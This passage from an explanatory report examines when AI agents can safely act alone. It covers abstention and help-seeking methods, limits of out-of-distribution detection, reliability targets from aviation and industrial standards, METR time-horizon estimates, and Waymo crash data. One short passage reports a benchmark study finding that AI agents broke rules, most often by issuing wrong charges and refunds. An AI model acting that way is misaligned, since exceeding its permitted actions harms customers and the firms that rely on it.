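Here *c* is the chance that the system is right, *L* is the loss if it is wrong and *a* is the cost of abstaining. Suppose having a clerk check an invoice costs $20. If a wrong payment would lose $10,000, the agent should pay only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.2%. If a wrong payment would lose $100, that threshold rises to 20%.

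The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *c*. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases, and Plaut and his collaborators found that language models tuned for chat estimate their chances of being right poorly. If the agent is 99.9% confident about a kind of invoice that it gets right only 60% of the time, it will take on an expected loss of $4,000 to save $20.

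A system can abstain without exact probabilities, as long as it can rank cases by how doubtful they are. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a system answers, and risk, its error rate on those cases. Suppose an agent would make 20 mistakes if it handled all 1,000 invoices in a batch. It gives the 100 most doubtful invoices to a clerk, and these include 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong. Coverage falls to 90%, and risk falls from 2% to about 0.6%.

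El-Yaniv and Wiener also study a cautious system that answers only when every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. If the data contain no errors and the correct rule is among those the system considers, it never makes a mistake, even on an unfamiliar case. But it may be useless. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this kind of caution can make a system abstain on every case, even when nothing has changed since training.

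### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a list of possible answers instead of one answer. To get lists that include the right answer at least 95% of the time, a firm could do the following:

1. Set aside 999 past invoices that the agent didn't train on and whose right answers are known.
2. Score how badly the agent's output fits the right answer for each one, for example by subtracting from 1 the probability the agent gave to that answer.
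3. Find the 950th-lowest score.
4. For a new invoice, list every answer whose score would be no higher than that.

If the list has exactly one answer, the agent acts on it, and otherwise it asks. The method requires the new invoice to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the 1,000 invoices were equally likely to come in any order. The score of the new invoice's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

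This works with any model, although a bad one will produce long lists and ask a lot of questions. But the 95% is an average, so the lists could include the right answer for all the common invoices and never for the rarest 5%.

Unfamiliar cases are also the ones most likely to break exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the method to a changed mix of inputs by giving each old case a weight:

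*w*(*x*) = probability of *x* in use / probability of *x* in the old data

If invoices in euros were 1% of the old data and are now 10% of the work, each old euro invoice counts ten times as much. This works only if the firm knows or can estimate the ratio and the right answer for any given invoice hasn't changed. If the old data contain no invoices of some kind, the ratio's denominator is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing examples. The extension therefore helps when a known kind of case becomes more common, but not when a new kind appears.

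### What researchers can prove about new kinds of case

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that holds even if the new cases look nothing like the old ones. One of their examples is a system that learned to classify lung scans before 2019 and then receives scans from patients with COVID-19. Their method handles yes-or-no questions:

1. Train a classifier on labelled examples in the usual way.
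2. Collect a batch of new cases, without the right answers.
3. Search for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
4. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until the search finds no more such rules.

The correct rule agrees with the classifier on all the old examples. If the classifier were wrong about many of the remaining new cases, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. So when the search ends, the classifier can be wrong about only a few of those cases.

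With high probability, the share of new cases that the system gets wrong and the share of ordinary cases that it needlessly rejects are each at most about √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*). Here *n* is the number of old examples and also the number of new cases, and *d* measures how flexible the rules are. For a simple rule that weighs up nine numbers, *d* is 10, so a million examples and a million new cases give a limit of about 2%. For a large neural network, *d* is so high that the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

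The method also requires that the right answers don't change and that the correct rule is among those it searches. It needs new cases in batches because a COVID scan might look normal on its own and suspicious only when grouped with others. A firm that pays invoices once a day could wait for a batch, but a self-driving car could not. The method also sets no fixed limit on how often the system abstains, so it might abstain on every new case if they are all of a new kind.

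Kalai and Kanade combine this approach with Chow's costs. They prove that a shift in the cases adds at most the cost of abstaining times the distance between the old and new distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If 10% of invoices are now of new kinds, the rest are unchanged and a check costs $20, the shift adds at most $2 per invoice to the ordinary cost of learning from limited data. An agent that guessed wrongly on every invoice of a new kind, at $10,000 per mistake, would lose an average of $1,000 per invoice. This result is the best theoretical support for the reply because it replaces the cost of failing on unfamiliar cases with the much lower cost of asking about them.

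### Asking before an irreparable mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and must avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at every step. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.99% safe per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

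Their first result supports the pessimists. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

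The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent mostly follows such an algorithm, but asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as runs get longer, the agent's rate of asking and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

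The proof relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

In this formula, π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and *L* is a constant. The formula means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity that put the two spots far apart.

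*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to do useful work as well as stay safe. Its upper limit on the number of questions asked over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Halving the limit on questions per step takes 16 times as many steps if *n* is 1, and about four million times as many if *n* is 10.

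The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely in an unfamiliar world by asking for help, but the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although giving the agent some initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Why no detector catches everything

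A perfect detector of unfamiliar cases may be impossible. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) study detectors that learn from familiar cases and then have to recognize unfamiliar ones of any kind. They prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn to do this reliably, which rules out a universal detector. One difficulty is that the same input could sometimes be either familiar or unfamiliar. They also identify practical settings in which detection is learnable, so a good detector for a particular job may still be possible.

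Their results are consistent with those of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose method examines the new cases before deciding and can reject as many as necessary. Its task is also easier, because it can accept an unfamiliar case if every plausible rule gives the same answer.

Plaut describes an experiment showing that a change obvious to a person can be hard for a detector to notice. He and his collaborators used CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert player when a detector raised an alarm, but two established types of detector did no better than handing over at random.

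Two simple methods worked best, but only moderately well. In one, the agent handed over control when it did not strongly prefer any action. In the other, it had a fixed chance of handing over at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finishing. Plaut notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. It would be a poor safeguard for an agent whose first mistake could be a large payment.

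### Most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose that 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar cases. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

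Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true, and one case in 2,000 is an unfamiliar case that the detector missed. This is still a big improvement on having no detector. A person has to check 590 cases instead of 10,000, and 95% of the unfamiliar ones are among them.

Whether the checks are worth their cost depends on how much a mistake costs. Only one in 1,000 of the firm's invoices is unfamiliar, so about 2% of this detector's alarms would be correct. At $20 per check, responding to the alarms would cost about $1.02 per invoice and cut the expected harm from $2 to 20 cents, assuming the clerks handled every flagged invoice correctly. If each mistake cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the same checks would prevent only 18 cents of harm per invoice. The firm would then do better with fewer alarms and more mistakes.

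### What has to happen after the alarm

Detecting an unfamiliar case prevents harm only if the system can then do something safe. Koopman gives four conditions for using remote assistants, the people who help driverless cars from a distance. These conditions also apply to other systems, as the invoice examples show.

| Condition | How a driverless car could fail it | How an invoice agent could fail it |
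|---|---|---|
| The system knows when to ask | It misreads a traffic light and is confident | It pays a duplicate bill without asking |
| The person understands the situation | The assistant doesn't know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back | The clerk sees the invoice but not the emails that explain it |
| The person has the time and the means to resolve it | Company policy forbids moving the car remotely | Payment is due within the hour, and the clerk has no authority to delay it |
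| The person rarely makes dangerous mistakes | The assistant says that a red light is green | The clerk approves a fraudster's bank details |

Koopman thinks every driverless-car incident in the news involves a failure to meet at least one of these conditions. He adds that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand the situation. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so it needs a safe action it can take by itself while it waits.

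Office work usually allows more time, but stopping halfway can cause problems. An agent that pauses after moving half of a firm's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable. Engineers can often avoid this by having the agent prepare all its changes as a draft that takes effect only when the job is finished.

A safe fallback can sometimes replace the person. Plaut describes a result he proved with Sarah Liaw about an agent that can either do its task or take a safe action that achieves nothing. The agent starts with situations close to its training and cautiously tries less familiar ones, learning where its skills stop working. Over time, its average results approach those of the best possible choices. But the proof assumes that results don't drop sharply as situations become less familiar, and that the mix of situations stays the same while the agent is in use. The second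 assumption is a serious limitation when the world keeps changing.

Many systems may also need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for a minute of help once an hour, at different times. About 17 assistants would be busy on average, so a company might employ 20. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and every car asked at the same moment, the last cars would wait about 50 minutes. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule therefore varies, and may be highest when conditions are most unusual.

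### The person who takes over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people can be a weak fallback for automated systems. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts too hard to automate. An operator who takes over when something goes wrong may need more skill than before, but has had less practice. People are also bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

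An agent that asks for help solves part of this problem, since nobody has to watch it constantly. But it doesn't prevent the loss of practice, which weakens the theorems about mentors because they assume the mentor stays equally good as the agent asks less and less often. If Bainbridge is right, a human mentor who gets fewer questions may give worse answers.

People may also trust the machine too much. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment in which people followed a robot during a simulated fire instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. False alarms could make this worse by teaching people that the system is usually right. If the clerks in the example with 590 alarms approved a fifth of the 95 genuinely unfamiliar cases without checking them, another 19 cases would go wrong or come out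 right by luck, on top of the five that the detector missed. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the clerks.

Htin, a lawyer, argues that organizations should be liable for negligence if they put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. He recommends training people on the system's failures, and sometimes making them record their own judgement before they see the system's. Neither measure helps if the person has no way to tell which judgement is right. Htin gives the example of a tool that detects tumours from patterns invisible to doctors. A doctor could not check the tool's answer by looking at the same image, but could still order another test.

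Firms can keep people in practice by giving them some of the routine work. If clerks also checked a random 1% of the invoices that the agent was ready to pay, they would stay familiar with normal invoices and might find some of the unfamiliar ones that the detector missed. Such finds would be rare. One in 1,000 of the firm's invoices is unfamiliar and the detector misses 5% of those, or one in every 20,000 invoices, so the checks would find an average of one for every 2 million invoices the firm received.

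## How reliable a system must be for high-stakes work, and whether that can be shown

Before a firm lets an agent act alone, it needs to know how rarely the agent must fail, and whether an affordable test could show that it fails that rarely. The answer to the first question depends on what the firm would do otherwise. Delegating a job makes sense if

*p* × *L* + *C* < total cost of the alternative

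where *p* is the chance of a failure that nobody catches, *L* is the average loss from one, and *C* is the cost of running and checking the agent. Suppose a clerk costs $8 in wages per invoice and makes mistakes that cost $3 on average, for a total of $11. The agent costs $1 to run and spot-check, so the firm comes out ahead if the agent's expected loss is below $10 per invoice. If a mistake costs $10,000, the agent has to fail on fewer than one invoice in 1,000, counting familiar and unfamiliar invoices together.

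That limit changes with the details of the job:

| Job | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| A mistake costs $10,000 and nobody reviews payments | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, but the bank can recover 90% of a wrong payment | 1 in 100 |
| The same as the first, but a clerk reviews every payment for $4 and catches 90% of mistakes | 1 in 167 |
| A mistake costs $10 million and nobody reviews payments | 1 in 1 million |

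Review helps less than recovery because the clerk's time uses up $4 of the $10 that the firm could otherwise afford to lose.

The rule uses averages, so it suits small losses that a firm can absorb repeatedly. For other kinds of harm, Koopman would add requirements that must be met regardless of savings elsewhere. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a minimum for each thing that matters and accepting only designs that meet them all. Besides the limits on risk to vulnerable groups mentioned earlier, his minimums for driverless cars include obeying the rules of the road and doing no more harm overall than human drivers.

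### Limits that engineers already use

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their survey of safety-critical industries. FAA guidance allows more frequent failures when they are less severe, at about one per 10 million hours for "hazardous" failures and one per 100,000 for "major" ones.

The figure of one failure per billion flight hours comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one serious accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so each could be allowed to happen no more than once per billion hours.

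IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels. Some equipment has to work only in a rare emergency, while other equipment works constantly, so each level has two ranges:

| Level | Chance of failing when an emergency comes | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of constant use |
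|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for level 4 as 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of its range for emergencies.

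Few office jobs need reliability close to the aviation target. But an AI system that made 60 life-or-death decisions an hour would have to fail less than once in 60 billion decisions to meet that target.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. This assumes that one error ruins the task. If the agent noticed and repaired nine in ten of its errors, its chance of finishing would rise from 37% to about 90%.

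METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can act autonomously. AI agents often finish tasks several times faster than people.

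The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any success rate *p* is

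horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × log₂(1/*p*)

By Ord's formula, a model's 99% horizon is log₂(1/0.99), or about 1/70, of its 50% horizon. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The formula implies that the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to about one minute.

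Ord's model also implies that the gap between 50% and 99% reliability is a delay rather than a permanent limit. When METR's horizons were doubling every seven months, he estimated that an agent would succeed at tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after it could succeed at them 50% of the time. METR's later results had horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the delay would be about two years.

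### Why the 10-minute figure is probably too high

Ord's formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on horizons, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested on an older set of tasks. A news item by Mordi gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, whereas Ord's formula would predict 93 minutes for the latter.

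Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task:

chance of success = 2^(−(task length / 50% horizon)^*k*)

Ord's model is the special case where *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

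This persuaded Ord. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate and concluded that his model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones, which include all tasks that an agent could do with high reliability. The table applies both versions of the model to a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, using 0.6 for *k*, the value Ord considers typical.

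| Success rate | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

METR's own 80% figure for Opus 4.6 was apparently a little over an hour, which is closer to the second column. But the 37-second figure is also too uncertain to plan around. METR's standard logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet Ord reports that the two differ by a factor of 20 at 99% reliability, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

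METR has about 230 tasks, and its method handles easy ones badly. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. When METR counted the model as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Without the occasional failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply on long ones.

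The 50% horizon used as the starting figure is also uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. By Ord's original formula, that range alone would put the 99% horizon anywhere from four minutes to almost an hour. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

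### Do agents fail at random or on particular tasks?

Hamilton's falling hazard could come from combining easier and harder tasks, even if no task becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. The overall failure rate starts at 5.5% a minute. After an hour, almost every attempt at the harder tasks has failed, so the rate among the attempts still running has dropped to about 1%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

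Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves cannot show whether an agent's hazard falls, stays constant or rises within each task, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated runs give more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of the same 30-minute task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a 60-minute task. Double successes would be rarer than this if the hazard fell during a task, and more common if it rose.

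Zhao found that double successes were not clearly rarer for any model in METR's data. In the older data, they were clearly more common for five leading models. That could mean mistakes build on each other, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that runs are independent, so a fault shared by several runs would look like a rising hazard. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and reports checking the proofs.

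Others doubt that task length measures a chain of equal steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats task length more like a chess rating, where a longer task is a stronger opponent rather than a longer series of games. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

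What a firm can safely delegate to an AI system depends greatly on whether the system's failures are random or tied to particular tasks. METR examined GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm can learn which tasks are in the first group, it can get much better than 50% reliability by delegating only those. This works for recurring tasks but not for a new kind of task, because the firm has no record of how the system performs on it.

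All of these figures come from well-specified tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities it tests are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America says that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on tasks needing judgement than on coding. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A firm should therefore treat a published horizon as a rough upper estimate of what an agent will manage on messier work.

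### A study of reliability itself

Rabanser and colleagues directly tested the reliability of 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

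They ran every task five times with the models' randomness turned down as far as possible. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was after it finished. They turned the results into twelve measures:

| Property | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same (four measures) | Low for all models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
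| Robustness | How well performance survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions (three measures) | Most models coped well with failures and formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score combining the two (three measures) | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are (two measures) | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

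Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, while discrimination measures how well its confidence scores separate successes from failures. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to check.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

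Their results are evidence that accuracy can rise without much improvement in consistency, but the overall score doesn't measure how often agents fail. An agent that fails every task on every run gets the highest possible score for consistency of outcome. If it improves until it succeeds on half of its runs at each task, that score falls to zero, even though the agent has become far more useful. The overall score can therefore stay flat while failures fall sharply, so someone applying the delegation rule also needs the failure rate.

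The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used only two sets of tasks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tested each agent with only one set of supporting software. Another AI model judged the safety violations. Turning down the models' randomness may have made them look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

Five runs of a task can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they are far too few to show that it is dependable. An agent that fails the task 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

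### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* shows that after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

To show that the invoice agent fails less than once in 1,000 invoices, the firm needs about 3,000 in a row without a costly mistake. At $4 each, a clerk could check them for $12,000, which a large firm could easily afford. If a single mistake would cost $10 million, the firm needs 3 million invoices, and checking them costs $12 million. One failure among *n* invoices raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need nearly 60% more invoices to show the same thing.

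Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

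At one failure per billion hours, testing becomes hopeless. It would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 machines running constantly. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *s* hours is

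*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The tester can be 99% confident only that it will last another ten hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that combining several programs does not make very high reliability easier to demonstrate. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that they fail independently often enough would take as much testing as demonstrating the required reliability directly. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI models trained on much the same data.

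Airliners rely on software whose failure could be catastrophic. Regulators require a strict development process for this software, rather than asking manufacturers to prove a failure rate of one in a billion by testing it. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that meets it and test that code thoroughly. Nobody can trace requirements through a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote.

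A more promising approach is to rely less on the AI by adding a simple safety device. Suppose a plant's AI controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 days, and a mechanical valve that prevents an explosion fails once in 10,000 emergencies. If the two failures are independent, an explosion happens about once in 10 million days. The valve is simple enough for engineers to understand and test thoroughly, and it doesn't depend on the controller's training data. This approach works only where somebody can state the dangerous outcome in advance and build a simple device to prevent it. That is possible for excess pressure in a tank, but usually not for a wrong medical diagnosis.

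### When a test result stops applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the system will do. That assumption can fail in two ways, even if the test itself was perfect.

Koopman warns that every software update, change of equipment or expansion into a new area can make past safety data less useful. A company that takes 12.5 years to collect its 275 million miles will have changed its software many times, so its earliest data will come from versions it no longer uses. Customers of an AI company may have less control over such changes, since the company can replace the model behind an agent.

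The work may also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent passes 3,000 trials, and then the firm buys a subsidiary whose unusual invoices make up 5% of the total. If the agent mishandles 40% of those, it now fails on 2% of all invoices, 20 times the limit the test seemed to guarantee.

Rare cases are a problem even if the mix of work stays the same. If one invoice in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three, and there is a 5% chance that it will contain none. Passing a test on that sample is good evidence that the agent's overall failure rate is low. But even if the agent handled three unfamiliar invoices correctly, its failure rate on unfamiliar invoices could still be as high as 63%. A firm that expects more unfamiliar work would need to test such cases separately, and would first have to find or invent enough of them.

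A firm can still give an agent more autonomy as the agent's record grows. If the firm accepts an expected loss of $10 per invoice, then under the 3/*n* rule it could cap payments at about $1,000 after 300 invoices without a mistake, $10,000 after 3,000 and $100,000 after 30,000. After a software update, the firm could run the new version on all the saved invoices overnight without paying any of them. A car company can't repeat its tests on real roads so quickly or safely. The saved invoices won't include kinds that no supplier has sent yet, so the firm should keep the cap low for any new kind until the agent has a record with it.

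## What driverless cars show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, first let its cars drive alone on public roads in a few places, built up a driving record, and then added new cities and kinds of road. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Driving is the longest public test of whether AI can do dangerous work alone, and the results so far provide some evidence for both sides.

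### A good record on ordinary streets

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they kept crashes that set off an airbag but not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

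Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes that injured someone. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for the figure to be reliable.

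The study relies on mileage data from Waymo and on judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. The human drivers were in the same areas in the same years, but not necessarily on the same streets or in the same weather. The study also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because 50 million miles is far short of the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock called for.

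Waymo estimates that, up to the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. More recently, Waymo has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. The company has an interest in reporting favorable numbers, but its figure for injury crashes is close to the IIHS one.

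Understanding AI also reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Somebody else ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
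| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

A few of the 48 crashes from behind probably happened because a Waymo car braked when the other driver didn't expect it. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of cars with human drivers.

On ordinary streets in several cities, cars with nobody at the wheel and only remote advice now crash less often than human drivers do. This counts against the broadest claims about limits on AI autonomy, such as Cummings's view that AI in safety-critical systems needs significant human oversight.

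### Closed lanes on the freeway

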